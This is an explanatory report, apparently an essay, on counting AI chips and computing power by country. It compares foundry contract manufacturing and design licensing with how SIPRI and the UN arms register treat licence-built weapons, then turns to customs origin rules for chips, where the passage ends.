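# Counting AI chips and compute, including chips made abroad or under licence

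## Who makes an AI chip, and what does production under licence mean?

An AI chip is a processor built to do the huge number of multiplications and additions needed to train and run an AI model. The best known are the graphics processing units (GPUs) made by the American company Nvidia. Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei and a few others design competing chips. Buyers now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on this hardware. Governments restrict its export, economists try to fit it into national accounts, and researchers use it to gauge how much AI a company or country can build. All of these groups have to count chips, and most want counts by country.

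It is hard to say who makes an AI chip because hardly any company makes one from start to finish. One firm designs the chip, another fabricates it, and a third builds it into a server, often in different countries. The country a chip is counted under depends on the counting rule, a stated convention for what counts as one unit, whom the unit belongs to, and at what moment.

When a foreign factory makes an AI chip, the chip's designer usually pays the factory. People sometimes call this production "under licence", but the term is nearly always wrong for AI chips. Under a licence, the manufacturer pays for the right to make the product, as in the arms trade, where one country may buy the right to build another's tank or aircraft.

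### One chip from design to user

Nvidia's engineers, many of them in California, design the B200, a GPU of the company's Blackwell generation. Their work produces a set of files. Nvidia is a fabless designer, meaning it owns no chip factory, so it sends the files to the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). TSMC is a foundry, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs. It prints the circuits onto silicon wafers and cuts each wafer into rectangles called dies.

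Before a data centre can use a bare die, a contractor has to join it to memory and mount it on a base that can carry power and signals. According to the trade publication I-Connect007, a Blackwell chip of this type holds two large computing dies and eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which TSMC connects using its chip-on-wafer-on-substrate (CoWoS) process. The finished object, called the package, is what most people mean by "one chip" or "one GPU".

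Nvidia then sells the package to a server maker, typically a company like Foxconn, which is Taiwanese and has plants in Mexico. Foxconn sells the finished server to a data centre owner such as Microsoft, which installs it in the United States and rents out its computing time. The renter can be anywhere; in this example, it is an AI developer in France.

Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026) supplies round prices for such a chain, and the table puts them next to the companies. (Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks AI hardware and its economics. The particular route and the French renter are illustrative.)

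| Step | Company and place | Owner after the step | Payment per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, United States | Nvidia | Nvidia pays its own staff |
| Fabrication and packaging | TSMC, Taiwan | Nvidia | Nvidia pays contractors $10,000 |
| Server assembly | Foxconn, Mexico | Foxconn | Foxconn pays Nvidia $40,000 |
| Installation | Microsoft, United States | Microsoft | Microsoft pays Foxconn $50,000 |
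| Use | AI developer, France | Microsoft | The developer pays Microsoft rent |

The prices are hypothetical but close to real ones. In the methodology for its dataset of AI chip sales, Epoch AI puts the production cost of a B200 at about $6,400 and cites Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, for a selling price of $30,000 to $40,000. It also cites an estimate by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis of $3.2 million to $3.5 million for a rack of 72 such GPUs, or $44,000 to $49,000 per GPU.

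So $30,000 of the $50,000 that Microsoft pays is Nvidia's markup, even though Nvidia did not make the chip in a factory of its own. The chip would be classed as mostly American if counted by value and as Taiwanese if counted by where it was made. On this route, it reached the United States from Mexico, already inside a finished server.

The production route also varies. Nvidia reports that production of Blackwell chips is under way at TSMC's plant in Phoenix, Arizona. But Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and Intel tout chips built in America* notes that all of those dies are still shipped across the Pacific for packaging, and that the American facilities that would package them will not start production before 2028. (I-Connect007 gives 2027 or 2028 for the main one, a plant that the packaging company Amkor is building in Arizona.) Nvidia's *Built in Fort Worth* describes a Texas factory where Wistron,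 another Taiwanese manufacturer, makes the boards that carry Nvidia's newer GB300 processors. A Blackwell chip can therefore be designed and fabricated in the United States, packaged in Taiwan and sent back to the United States for assembly.

Company accounts do not settle the matter either, because the direct buyer is often a server maker. Nvidia assigns revenue to the country where the customer has its headquarters, according to *Segment Information*, a note to its accounts for the fiscal year that ended in January 2026. The company estimates that 76% of its data-centre revenue from customers headquartered in Taiwan came from end customers in the United States and Europe. AMD, Nvidia's closest rival in general-purpose AI chips, assigns sales to the country of the customer's billing address, according to its *Form 10-K* for 2025, the annual report it files with the US securities regulator.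 The two companies could therefore report sales to the same server maker under different countries.

### What the word "licence" covers

Three quite different things go by this name.

An export licence is a government's permission to ship a controlled item. It does not determine who may manufacture that item. In 2025, AMD booked about $440 million in net inventory and related charges because of US export controls on the MI308, a GPU it had designed for the Chinese market. Without a licence, AMD could not sell the chip to its intended buyers, but nobody's right to make it changed.

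A manufacturing licence is a private contract in which the owner of a design gives another company the right to make products from it, usually for a fee, a royalty on each sale or both. The licensee owns the products it makes.

A component or software licence covers part of the product. A chip designer may buy the right to use a ready-made processor core, a memory interface or a design program, and build a chip that is otherwise its own work. Such licences are routine. In its annual report for 2022, AMD lists payments for software, technology and intellectual-property licences among its ordinary purchase commitments, along with wafers.

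Headlines blur these meanings, and the verb "licenses" adds to the confusion because its subject can be either the technology's owner or the buyer. In Design-Reuse's *AMD Licenses x86 To China*, AMD owns the technology and receives the money. In TechRepublic's *Nvidia Licenses Groq AI Inference Technology in $20B Deal*, Nvidia is the buyer. Neither headline concerns an export licence, though a reader who follows chip controls might well assume that the first one does.

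### Contract manufacturing and licensed production

To tell how a chip came to be made, it helps to ask who pays whom and who owns the output.

In contract manufacturing, the designer pays the maker and owns or sells what the maker produces. Nvidia and TSMC are the standard example. Nvidia pays TSMC to make its chips. As Epoch AI stresses in its GDP report, TSMC pays Nvidia nothing for the designs. TSMC needs the design files to make the chips, but it doesn't buy a licence from Nvidia and has no B200s of its own to sell.

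In licensed production, the maker pays another party for the right to use its design, then sells or keeps the chips it makes.

AMD's 2022 report describes both arrangements in the same note to its accounts, each through joint ventures with a Chinese partner. AMD holds 15% of two ventures with affiliates of Tongfu Microelectronics. These ventures assemble, test and package chips for AMD, which bought $1.7 billion of services and goods from them in 2022. AMD also holds stakes in two ventures with Hygon, which the report calls Higon or THATIC. It licensed some of its intellectual property to these ventures in February 2016, and recorded $102 million of income from the deal in 2022. Grouping both arrangements as "AMD chips made in China" would obscure whose products the chips are. Those packaged by the Tongfu ventures are AMD products and appear in AMD's sales, while the Hygon ventures sell their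 own products and AMD receives only a milestone payment and a royalty.

Changing the contract for the example chip could greatly change the recorded value of trade without changing the count of physical chips. Suppose TSMC bought the right to make B200s, spent $10,000 on each, sold it to Foxconn for $40,000 and paid Nvidia a $30,000 royalty. The same machines would make the same chip, and every company would keep the same profit. But TSMC would now be the seller, and Epoch AI notes that statisticians in both countries would record an export of American intellectual property to Taiwan. Under the actual contract, there is no such payment to record.

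### Where the real arrangements fall

Google's AI chip, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), is still made by contract manufacturing, but with another company between Google and the manufacturer. According to Epoch AI's sales methodology, Google designs the high-level architecture, while Broadcom, an American chip company, handles the physical design and orders the chips from TSMC. Google then buys the finished chips from Broadcom. For the seventh-generation TPU, Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom pays $4,600 to $5,500 per chip to have it made and charges Google around $12,000. This margin is large for a contractor because Broadcom does some of the design work. The arrangement is not production under licence, because Broadcom sells the chips back to Google, which designed their architecture.

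In a regulatory filing of April 2026, Broadcom announced a long-term agreement to "develop and supply" future generations of TPUs for Google. Reuters' *Broadcom signs long-term deal to develop Google's custom AI chips* (2026) reports that the agreement runs to 2031 and that the companies did not disclose financial terms. The announcement could complicate the classification, because from 2027 the AI developer Anthropic is to obtain about 3.5 gigawatts of TPU-based computing capacity "through Broadcom". This would closely resemble licensed production if Broadcom sold Google-designed chips to a third party and paid Google for the design, but the classification would stay the same if Google bought the capacity and rented it out. The published terms do not settle which arrangement applies.

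Amazon keeps more of the work in-house. It bought the chip designer Annapurna Labs, whose team designs the Trainium series, and it hires the design firms Marvell and Alchip to help. Epoch AI reports that this work is much less lucrative for the two firms than the TPU is for Broadcom, and cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that one Trainium2 costs Amazon about $4,000. Trainium production is also contract manufacturing, because Amazon pays for the design help and manufacture and owns the resulting chips.

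The Hygon deal is the clearest case of a manufacturing licence in this part of the industry. AMD gave its joint ventures with a Chinese partner rights to technology for x86 processors, the family of general-purpose server and PC chips that Intel and AMD dominate. Design-Reuse reported that the fee was $293 million plus royalties, and that Intel might object because its own agreement with AMD barred sub-licensing of x86. WikiChip's *THATIC* records that AMD took 51% of one of the two ventures and the Chinese partner held 49%. *Chinese Company Building x86 Chips Under Joint Venture With AMD* (Burt, 2018) reported that by July 2018 Hygon was producing server chips modelled on AMD's Epyc design.

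In June 2019 the US Commerce Department put THATIC and the joint ventures on its Entity List, a register of foreign parties to whom American companies may not ship controlled goods without an export licence. The listing restricted what suppliers could ship to Hygon, but it did not end payments under the design licence, and AMD received $102 million three years later.

There are two reasons not to count Hygon's output as licence-built AI chips. The first is that the licensed products are central processing units (CPUs), which run general software, rather than AI accelerators. Hygon also sells what the encyclopedia entry *Hygon Information Technology* calls deep-learning processors, but AMD's description of its 2016 licence does not mention them, and a joint venture alone does not show that they are based on AMD's designs. The second is that Hygon is fabless. It holds the right to the design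 and owns the output but pays a foundry to fabricate the chips, so the "maker" in licensed production can be a company that does no fabrication.

Arm and Tenstorrent regularly license their designs to other companies. Arm, based in Britain, licenses processor architectures and cores to much of the electronics industry, including Nvidia. Nvidia's most common server rack has one Grace CPU, which uses Arm cores, for every two Blackwell GPUs. Arm's licence covers only a component of Nvidia's product, so the B200 is not an Arm chip made under licence. Tenstorrent, a North American start-up, sells its own AI accelerators and also licenses its processor and AI cores to companies that want to build chips around them. A licensee that made and sold a complete Tenstorrent accelerator design would be doing licensed production, while one that put a Tenstorrent core into its own larger chip would not,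 or only in part. Counting the chips therefore requires knowing what a "Tenstorrent licence" covers. The volumes are probably small for now, as Epoch AI names Cerebras, Groq and SambaNova, but not Tenstorrent, when it surveys the more established AI chip start-ups.

Nvidia is the licensee in the largest licensing deal by value. Groq, an American start-up that designs chips for inference (running AI models after training), announced that it had licensed its inference technology to Nvidia on a non-exclusive basis and that its founder, president and other staff would join Nvidia. Groq continues as an independent company. Its announcement gives no price, but press reports such as TechRepublic's put it at $20 billion, about 9% of Nvidia's fiscal 2026 revenue of $215.9 billion (Nvidia, 2026).

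Epoch AI calls Nvidia's deal with Groq a quasi-acquisition, which seems accurate for the staff who moved, but legally the technology remains licensed. The Energy Mag's *Nvidia reports 215.9 billion in FY 2026 revenue* links the agreement to the launch of a product called Nvidia Groq. If Nvidia sells chips built substantially to Groq's design, they will meet the definition of licensed production, with Nvidia as the licensee and a foundry fabricating them under contract. A count that strictly followed the contracts would have to classify them as Groq chips made under licence by Nvidia, though few people would call them that, since the engineers who designed them now work at Nvidia.

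As far as the public record shows, almost none of today's AI chip output is licence-built in the strict sense. Epoch AI's sales dataset covers six designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei and Cambricon), and Epoch AI thinks all others together account for less than 10% of the world's stock of AI computing power. All six design their own main chips and have foundries make them, although Google shares the design work with Broadcom. Any licence-built accelerators must therefore be in the remainder, much of which is also contract-made, such as the chips Meta develops with Broadcom.

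The licensing income of AMD and Cambricon also gives no sign of a large hidden volume of licensed production. AMD recorded $67 million of licensing gains in 2025, equal to about 0.2% of its $34.6 billion revenue. That accounting line included the Hygon income in 2022, but the 2025 table does not break it down. Cambricon, a Chinese designer whose chips are made by the Chinese foundry SMIC, earned 412,000 yuan from licensing intellectual property in 2024, or 0.03% of its revenue. Income is an imperfect guide to volume, since a cheap licence could cover many chips. The Groq technology is the most likely source of larger volumes.

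### The units

"One chip" can mean a die or a package, and Nvidia's current products have two dies per package. In late 2025 Huang said Nvidia had shipped six million Blackwell GPUs outside China. Epoch AI points out that he was counting dies, and that the number of packages was three million. Comparing his figure with a package count of Nvidia's earlier H100s would therefore overstate the relative number of Blackwell chips by a factor of two.

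Packages also differ enormously in power, so most counts convert them into some measure of computing. The one in US export controls is total processing performance, or TPP. It is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation:

TPP = (trillions of operations per second) × (bits per operation)

Bit length is the number of binary digits that the chip uses for each number it handles. Shorter numbers are less precise and quicker to process, so a raw speed means little without it. Huawei's Ascend 910B, one of China's main AI chips, has a usual rating of 320 trillion 16-bit operations per second:

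320 × 16 = 5,120

At 8 bits the same chip runs twice as fast, at 640 trillion operations per second, and 640 × 8 is again 5,120. Multiplying by the bit length prevents a manufacturer from doubling its score just by quoting the speed for shorter numbers. For comparison, the H20, a GPU that Nvidia weakened for sale to China, has a TPP of 2,368, according to an analysis by the brokerage Bernstein cited by Epoch AI.

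The TPP formula is exact, but the performance ratings used in it are often uncertain. Published ratings for variants of the 910B run from 280 to 400 trillion operations, which would put its TPP between 4,480 and 6,400. For Cambricon's Siyuan 590, the same Bernstein analysis gives a TPP of 4,493, but the 16-bit rating of 345 trillion operations in other reports would imply 5,520.

Researchers more often use the H100-equivalent, or H100e, which is a chip's computing performance divided by that of one Nvidia H100, the dominant AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* bases the comparison on peak 8-bit operations per second. An H100 can perform roughly 1,980 trillion per second. A 910B can perform 640 trillion, so on paper it is worth about 0.32 H100e. Amazon's Trainium2 is worth about two-thirds of an H100e.

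Both measures use a chip's peak arithmetic speed on paper and ignore its memory. Nvidia's H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory against the H100's 80, which makes it the better chip for many models, but its arithmetic rating is practically the same, so the two count as equal in H100-equivalents (H100e). The unit is therefore a decent way to add up unlike chips, but it is poorly suited to deciding which of two similar chips is more useful.

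### Who counts, and why

Customs services count goods that cross a border. They need a description, a value and a country of origin to charge duty and compile trade statistics. If Nvidia sells a server maker packaged chips that are going from Taiwan to Mexico, the sale does not appear in American customs data, no matter how much Nvidia is paid in California.

National statisticians, such as those at the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, want to measure value. They need to know how much of the $50,000 counts as American production and how much as imports, and a count of packages would not help them.

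Export-control agencies care about a chip's capability and its end user. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security handles export controls. In the example, the bureau would care less about the Mexican assembly plant than about the chip's TPP and the identity of the server's final recipient, or perhaps of the French developer who rents time on it.

Researchers count chips because computing capacity limits what AI developers can train and run, and because public data on that capacity are incomplete. They mostly work from company revenue, prices and disclosures, and they have to decide when to count a chip. When Amazon announced in February 2026 that 1.4 million Trainium2 chips had "landed", Epoch AI had to consider whether that meant delivered or already in operation.

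No treaty yet provides for inspectors to count AI chips, but several proposals for an international agreement on AI would have states declare their chips and let others verify the declarations. An inspector in Microsoft's data centre could find the B200, read its serial number and count it once, without knowing what the server maker Foxconn paid for it. But the inspector would still need a rule for whether to count it toward the country that designed it, the country that fabricated it, the country where it is installed, or the country whose developer is using it.

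## How do arms-trade registers count weapons built under licence?

Arms researchers faced the inspector's problem long before anyone proposed counting chips. Many armies use tanks and aircraft built in their own country to a foreign company's design, under the kind of manufacturing licence that is rare for AI chips. Such a tank never crosses a border in finished form. Someone counting the arms trade could treat it as an import from the designer's country, treat it as home production, or leave it out. The main registers differ in which of these they do.

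### SIPRI's register and its unit

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) keeps a database of arms transfers since 1950. The World Peace Foundation's *How big is the International Arms Trade* (2018) calls it the most widely cited source on the subject and the one generally accepted as most authoritative. SIPRI compiles it from open sources such as trade magazines, defence budgets, and reports by companies and governments, and publishes the data in two forms.

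The transfer register has one entry per deal. According to SIPRI's *Sources and methods*, each entry gives:

- the number of items ordered
- the weapon's designation and a short description
- the year of the order or, for licensed production, the year of the licence
- the year or years of delivery
- the number delivered or produced
- comments, such as the price or the weapon's intended use

Brackets around a figure mean that it is uncertain or estimated by SIPRI. SIPRI's *Arms Watch*, a 1993 study, reprints the register for 1992. A typical licensed entry, under Switzerland with Germany as licensor, lists 345 Leopard-2 tanks ordered under a 1983 licence, production from 1987 to 1992, and 336 tanks built so far.

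A register can't show whether a country's imports rose or fell overall, because tanks and submarines do not add up. SIPRI therefore also publishes tables in a unit of its own, the trend-indicator value (TIV), which does for weapons roughly what the H100-equivalent does for chips:

TIV of a delivery = items delivered × value of one new item × condition factor

SIPRI bases the value of one item on a core set of weapons whose unit production costs it knows. For any other weapon, it looks for the closest match in the core set and compares weight, speed, range, payload, electronics, armament and year of production. The condition factor is 1 for a new weapon, 0.66 for a used one significantly refurbished or modified by the supplier, and 0.40 for any other used weapon.

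SIPRI's method for calculating trend-indicator values (TIVs) assumes that a weapon's cost roughly tracks its military worth. SIPRI's *Sources and methods for arms transfers data*, which describes a 2006 revision, gives the example of a $10 million combat aircraft counting as twice the military resource of a $5 million one. A TIV doesn't measure the price paid, so an aircraft given as aid has the same TIV as the same aircraft sold at full price. SIPRI warns against comparing TIVs with GDP, military spending or sales.

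SIPRI illustrates the calculation with four deliveries from 2025:

| Delivery | Calculation | TIV, millions |
|---|---|---|
| New F-15 fighters, United States to Qatar | 6 × 75 | 450 |
| Second-hand Rafale fighters, France to Croatia | 4 × 55 × 0.40 | 88 |
| Aircraft engines, United Kingdom to United Arab Emirates | 2 × 6 | 12 |
| K-9 howitzers, built in Australia under South Korean licence | 2 × 4.5 | 9 |

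The K-9 Thunder is a self-propelled gun designed in South Korea. In 2025, Australia's army received two that were produced in Australia, and SIPRI records them as a transfer of 9 million TIV from South Korea to Australia. SIPRI would have recorded the same value if the guns had been produced in South Korea and shipped to Australia.

Until 2006, SIPRI estimated what share of a licence-built weapon the licensor had contributed, for instance in parts, and counted only that share as trade. For a German-designed submarine built in India, the share was 90%. If SIPRI had put South Korea's share of the K-9s at 50%, the two guns would have counted for 4.5 million. SIPRI dropped the method because the shares were hard to estimate and had large margins of error, and it recalculated the whole series back to 1950. SIPRI still identifies licensed production in the register, but the work done by the recipient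 no longer lowers the TIV.

### The rule and its exceptions

A licence-built weapon counts as a transfer from the licensor's state to the recipient's state. SIPRI counts the transfer in the year the recipient's armed forces receive the finished weapon, regardless of where it was built or handed over. The register records the licence date in a separate field.

SIPRI leaves out weapons if it is confident that a factory built them without a licence, in breach of one, or after the licensor had withdrawn it. This fits a broader condition in its current methods that the supplier must hand over the weapons voluntarily. That condition also excludes captured weapons and deliveries that lacked proper authorisation from the supplier's or recipient's government, although SIPRI's methods after the 2006 revision still included illegal deliveries.

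SIPRI records a weapon that two or more states produce together as coming from the state where final assembly took place, whereas the place of assembly has no effect on the supplier of a licence-built weapon. Major components can also have their own supplier. The engines in the table count as British, although France supplied the aircraft that use them. Under the 2006 revision, SIPRI subtracts the value of such components from that of the aircraft, vehicle or ship to avoid counting them twice.

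A licensee may also export what it builds. Greece, for example, built the Steyr 4K 7FA, an Austrian armoured personnel carrier, under licence as the Leonidas. In the 1992 register, SIPRI listed the vehicles Greece built for itself as transfers from Austria and those it sold to Cyprus as transfers from Greece, so the recorded supplier depended on the buyer.

### Fifteen aircraft from Voronezh

The validity condition mattered when SIPRI had to decide how to treat 15 Russian-built An-148 transport aircraft. The Ukrainian company Antonov designed the An-148 as a civilian passenger aircraft and holds the rights to it. In 2005 Antonov licensed production to the Voronezh Aircraft Manufacturing Company (VASO) in Russia. In 2013 VASO received an order to build the 15 aircraft for the Russian military.

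In June 2014, after Russia had annexed Crimea and amid evidence that it was arming separatists in eastern Ukraine, the Ukrainian government announced a ban on military exports to Russia. VASO continued with the order anyway and delivered the last aircraft in 2018.

SIPRI knew of no major weapons shipped from Ukraine to Russia after 2014. Yet its summary for 2016–20 listed Russia as the second-largest recipient of Ukrainian arms, because it counted the An-148s built in Russia under licence. It looked to readers as though Ukraine had broken its own embargo to supply Russia, which was arming Ukraine's enemies.

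SIPRI defended the entry by citing evidence about the licence. In 2019 a Ukrainian media outlet quoted Antonov's parent company, UkrOboronProm, as saying that production in Russia had continued under the agreement. In 2016 VASO's parent, United Aircraft Corporation, announced that it would build no more An-148s after completing the original order. SIPRI took this as a sign that the licence was still valid and that Russia did not intend to continue production with substitute parts. It was also unclear whether the ban covered existing agreements or applied at all to an aircraft designed for civilian passengers.

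Whether to count 15 aircraft or none depends on where VASO got its components. Under the agreement, Ukraine was reportedly to supply components making up about 30% of each aircraft. If the ban stopped those deliveries, VASO must either have had enough parts in stock or have violated the licence by replacing them with Russian ones. SIPRI's note on the entry gives both possibilities, and the publicly available evidence does not show which is true.

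SIPRI kept the 15 aircraft, dated to 2018, because it considered the evidence against a valid licence weak and contradictory. It says it would remove the relevant aircraft given compelling evidence that Ukraine had terminated the agreement or that Russia had violated its terms. This is a reasonable way to handle an uncertain entry, but it requires stronger evidence to remove a transfer than to include one, since SIPRI includes cases where an approved transfer is only reasonably probable.

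### What governments report to the United Nations

The United Nations Register of Conventional Arms (UNROCA) relies on voluntary reports from governments rather than on researchers. The General Assembly created it in December 1991, with Iraq's arms build-up before the Gulf War in mind. Each year the UN asks states how many weapons they exported and imported in seven categories: battle tanks, armoured combat vehicles, large artillery, combat aircraft, attack helicopters, warships, and missiles with their launchers.

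Governments have never agreed on a common definition of a transfer. An information booklet from the United Nations (2001) instead offers a guideline that a transfer involves not only physical movement into or out of a country but also a change in who holds title to the equipment and controls it. Title and control matter more than movement, so if a state sells tanks that it has stationed abroad to the host country, both should report a transfer even though the tanks don't move. Neither should report one if the state ships more tanks to its own troops there, because it still owns and controls them.

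A licence-built weapon doesn't fit this guideline because the finished weapon doesn't cross a border and the licensor never owns it, so has no title to pass on. The booklet's rulings on similar cases also suggest that it isn't a reportable transfer. States should not report components. They may report a complete weapon shipped as a kit, but need not, and the importing state can instead list it as national production once it is assembled. When several countries produce a weapon together, the final exporter reports it, and only when the complete weapon is exported.

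SIPRI's 1993 study reached the same conclusion, that licensed production is "simply national production" for the purposes of the Register and exempt from reporting. But the General Assembly invites states to add background information on what their forces procure from national production. Some developing countries had pressed for this and made it a condition of accepting the Register. A register of transfers alone shows what importers acquire, but not what countries with their own arms industries build for themselves.

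The UN Register requests data on arms imports and exports, but has only ever invited states to report national procurement. For 2001, the Register's best year up to then, 126 governments submitted reports but only 29 included national procurement, according to an expert group's report (United Nations, 2003). The group could not agree to raise the status of this information. A later group's report (United Nations, 2016) still describes it as something states are invited to provide, and the UN disarmament office's *Note verbale UNROCA Reporting Cycle 2026* (UNODA, 2026) still calls on states "in a position to do so" to provide it voluntarily. A licence-built weapon therefore usually appears in the Register only if its government chooses to report it as national procurement.

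The Arms Trade Treaty, which took effect in December 2014, requires its members to report imports and exports annually. Wezeman (2019), in *Reporting to the United Nations Register of Conventional Arms for 2017*, found that the treaty's minimum data and reporting format were almost identical to the Register's. Treaty members may, however, report the transfers they authorised rather than those that took place, and may give financial values instead of numbers of items. Even so, where a state reported to both for 2017, its two reports differed only marginally. Licence-built weapons therefore probably fall outside treaty reports for the same reason they fall outside the UN's transfer returns. The treaty had a higher reporting rate, with 61% of the states that owed a report for 2017 submitting one by March 2019, compared with 25% of UN members for the Register.

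### The same weapons in two registers

Finding a case where SIPRI and UN records differ because of licensing takes care, since arms reports disagree for many other reasons. Governments use different dates, interpret the seven categories differently, or don't report. For example, the United States does not report weapons it leases to other countries, but the recipients often do. Of the 83 import entries that Wezeman examined for 2017, only 20 matched an exporter's report.

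SIPRI counted Switzerland's Leopard-2 tanks as transfers from Germany, but the UN Register's transfer returns left them out. For 1992, the Register's first year, SIPRI recorded 72 such tanks, all built in Switzerland. Germany reported exporting tanks to six other countries that year but none to Switzerland, and Switzerland reported no tank imports. The only tanks bound for Switzerland in the transfer returns were six obsolete ones from Britain, which the British government noted were for museums.

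Two other weapons from that year show how governments can depart from the usual treatment:

| Weapon in 1992 | SIPRI's count | UN returns |
|---|---|---|
| Leopard-2 tank, built in Switzerland | 72 from Germany | None |
| Steyr/Leonidas carrier, built in Greece for its own use | About 60 from Austria | 68, which Greece listed as national production |
| Type-1500 submarine, built in India | 1 from Germany | 1 kit, which Germany reported and India did not |

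The licensing rule explains why SIPRI names Austria as the supplier, but not the difference between 60 and 68 carriers. SIPRI estimated the number, and the Greek government presumably knew it. For the submarine, Germany went beyond what the Register required, and the two sources agree on the number. An analyst who compared only totals could easily mistake an estimation error for a difference in rules, or miss a difference in rules because the numbers happened to match.

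Weapons supplied as kits are also hard to classify, because some licensees do little more than unpack, assemble and paint the parts. SIPRI noted that it might record such a weapon as a direct delivery while the two governments considered it licensed production. In a case of the opposite kind, Belgium and Italy both reported a transfer of ten A-109 attack helicopters, although according to SIPRI's sources a Belgian plant had assembled them with some local input.

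Licensed production was a large part of the gap between the registers. SIPRI's list for 1992 had 418 deals for weapons in the UN's categories. Of these, 78 were for licensed production and 197 were orders with no delivery that year, which left 143 that could be compared with the UN's data. Licence-built vehicles made up 42% of the armoured combat vehicles SIPRI counted. These proportions are more than thirty years old and are not a reliable guide to today's arms trade, but they show how much a register's definitions can reduce its count.

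The 2016 expert group repeated an estimate that reports to the Register cover around 90% of the world's international arms transfers. This presumably means transfers as the Register defines them, so the same reports would cover a smaller share under SIPRI's broader definition.

### Does the place of production matter?

SIPRI defends its rule by arguing that the exact place of production is relatively unimportant for tracking how military capabilities move between states. This argument is persuasive for the K-9. Australia's army has two more howitzers of South Korean design, and it can fire them as far as if they had been built in South Korea. The licensor also usually supplies some components or support, so the relationship with the foreign supplier continues. If SIPRI left out licensed production, a country could appear to stop importing arms just by moving final assembly to its own territory.

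However, the rule does not track capability consistently. If VASO did replace the Ukrainian parts without permission, SIPRI would remove the 15 aircraft from its database, even though Russia's military would still have them and they would still be based on a Ukrainian design. The count depends on the licensor's consent, regardless of where the weapons are built. This is sensible for recording which states willingly arm which others, but it misses unlicensed copies when used to measure how much foreign technology a military has obtained. A similar rule for AI chips would also miss unlicensed copies.

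The rule also gives a bought weapon and a licence-built one the same value, although the licensee may have gained more. A country that can build a howitzer may be able to repair it, replace losses or adapt the design when the supplier is unwilling to help. SIPRI's database excludes technology transfers, so it counts the weapons produced but not the ability to make them. For the same reason, the count lags behind the licence. Switzerland acquired its Leopard-2 licence in 1983, but the tanks entered the count from 1987 on, as the army received them.

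For some other purposes the rule is plainly misleading:

- Someone checking whether a state obeyed an embargo needs to know what left its territory and when. The An-148 figures suggest that Ukraine was supplying Russia in years when SIPRI had no evidence that any major weapon crossed the border.
- Someone studying jobs or the size of an arms industry needs to credit Australian factories with the howitzers they build. Lopes Silva has proposed using SIPRI's methods to value what governments buy from their own industries, with a test on five South American countries for 1960 to 2015. Adding such figures to SIPRI's import totals would count licence-built weapons twice unless the analyst removed them from one side.
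- Someone asking how dependent a military is on foreign shipments can be misled by a high import total. In 1992 SIPRI ranked India as the leading importer among developing countries, but its register showed that most of that trade was licensed production, including an estimated 60 T-72 tanks built under Soviet licence. The 2006 revision made this problem worse, because licence-built weapons now count at full value.

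Users of the register can correct for much of this, since it identifies licensed deals and gives the year of the licence. They can move the K-9s from South Korea's exports to Australian production if their question requires it. They can't do this with the TIV tables, which add the 9 million to everything else South Korea supplied.

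## Which country do customs records assign a chip to?

Customs services, unlike SIPRI, record only goods that physically enter or leave their territory, regardless of who designed, owns or profits from them. Chips that Nvidia sells from Taiwan to Mexico can therefore appear in those two countries' records but not in American ones. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis told Epoch AI that customs documents contain no information on such sales, "as the goods do not cross the US border".

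Goods that cross a border have both a country of shipment, where they set out from, and a country of origin, where customs law considers them to have been made. The two countries can differ. Tariffs that vary by country generally depend on origin, because otherwise an importer could avoid them by sending the goods through a third country.

Customs officers in China and the United States assign a chip's origin to the country where it last underwent a "substantial transformation", meaning a step that turned the inputs into a different product. The two countries test for this in different ways.

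### The Chinese notice of April 2025

On 11 April 2025, the day before China raised its tariff on American goods from 84% to 125%, the state-backed China Semiconductor Industry Association sent its members an urgent notice. It recommended that importers declare the location of the wafer fabrication plant as the origin of an integrated circuit, whether or not the chip is packaged. SMM's *Regarding the "Origin" Identification Rules* (2025) reproduces the notice.

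The argument depends on tariff codes. Customs services around the world classify goods using the Harmonized System, in which a code's first four digits identify a broad heading and further digits narrow it down. Under the Chinese regulations quoted with the notice, the main sign of a substantial transformation is a change in the product's code. Officials use other criteria, such as the share of value added, only if the code change doesn't reflect the transformation.

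The association said the relevant change for chips is in the four-digit code. Blank silicon wafers come under heading 3818, and fabrication turns them into integrated circuits, which come under heading 8542. That heading covers both packaged and unpackaged circuits, so packaging does not change the code or the origin.

China's 125% tariff applied to goods of US origin. Nvidia and AMD design their chips in the United States, but most of those chips escaped the tariff because TSMC fabricates them in Taiwan. The tariff did apply to chips from Texas Instruments and Intel. Trivium China's *China says 125% tariff will hit US-origin chips* explains that these companies fabricate chips in the United States and then ship them to Southeast Asia for packaging. Those chips would have avoided the tariff if origin depended on where a chip is packaged, while a rule based on the designer's nationality would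 have made all four companies pay.

Intel was only partly affected, because it also buys wafers from Taiwanese foundries. Tom's Hardware's *China's new semiconductor rule spares Taiwan fabs* therefore lists it among both the companies spared and those hit. Nvidia's exemption also depends on where each chip is fabricated. The Blackwell dies that TSMC makes in Phoenix would count as American under the notice, even though they go to Taiwan for packaging. (US export controls on sales to China are a separate matter.)

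Investors expected the rule to send work to Chinese foundries. Chen reports in *China amends ‘place of origin’ in boost to local semiconductor manufacturers* that shares in SMIC rose 5.9% that Friday and those of Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry, rose 14%.

The notice reads more like an interpretation of existing rules than a change to them, though Tom's Hardware reported that Chinese customs had changed its rules. It cites existing regulations and comes from an industry association that can only recommend how to fill in a declaration.

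### Fabrication also decides under US rulings

Tom's Hardware also said that the United States, in contrast, would count a chip fabricated in Taiwan and packaged in China as Chinese. US customs rulings contradict this claim.

The American test is whether processing has given a product a new name, character or use. Officials apply it case by case, in letters to companies that ask for a ruling. In 1980 they decided that assembly conferred origin, reasoning that a bare die had no functional use until someone attached leads and encapsulated it. Later rulings also focused on function but reached a different result for newer technology. In 2020, for example, US customs ruled that transistors with American substrates, Italian fabrication and Chinese packaging were Italian, because they were usable as transistors once the work in Italy was complete.

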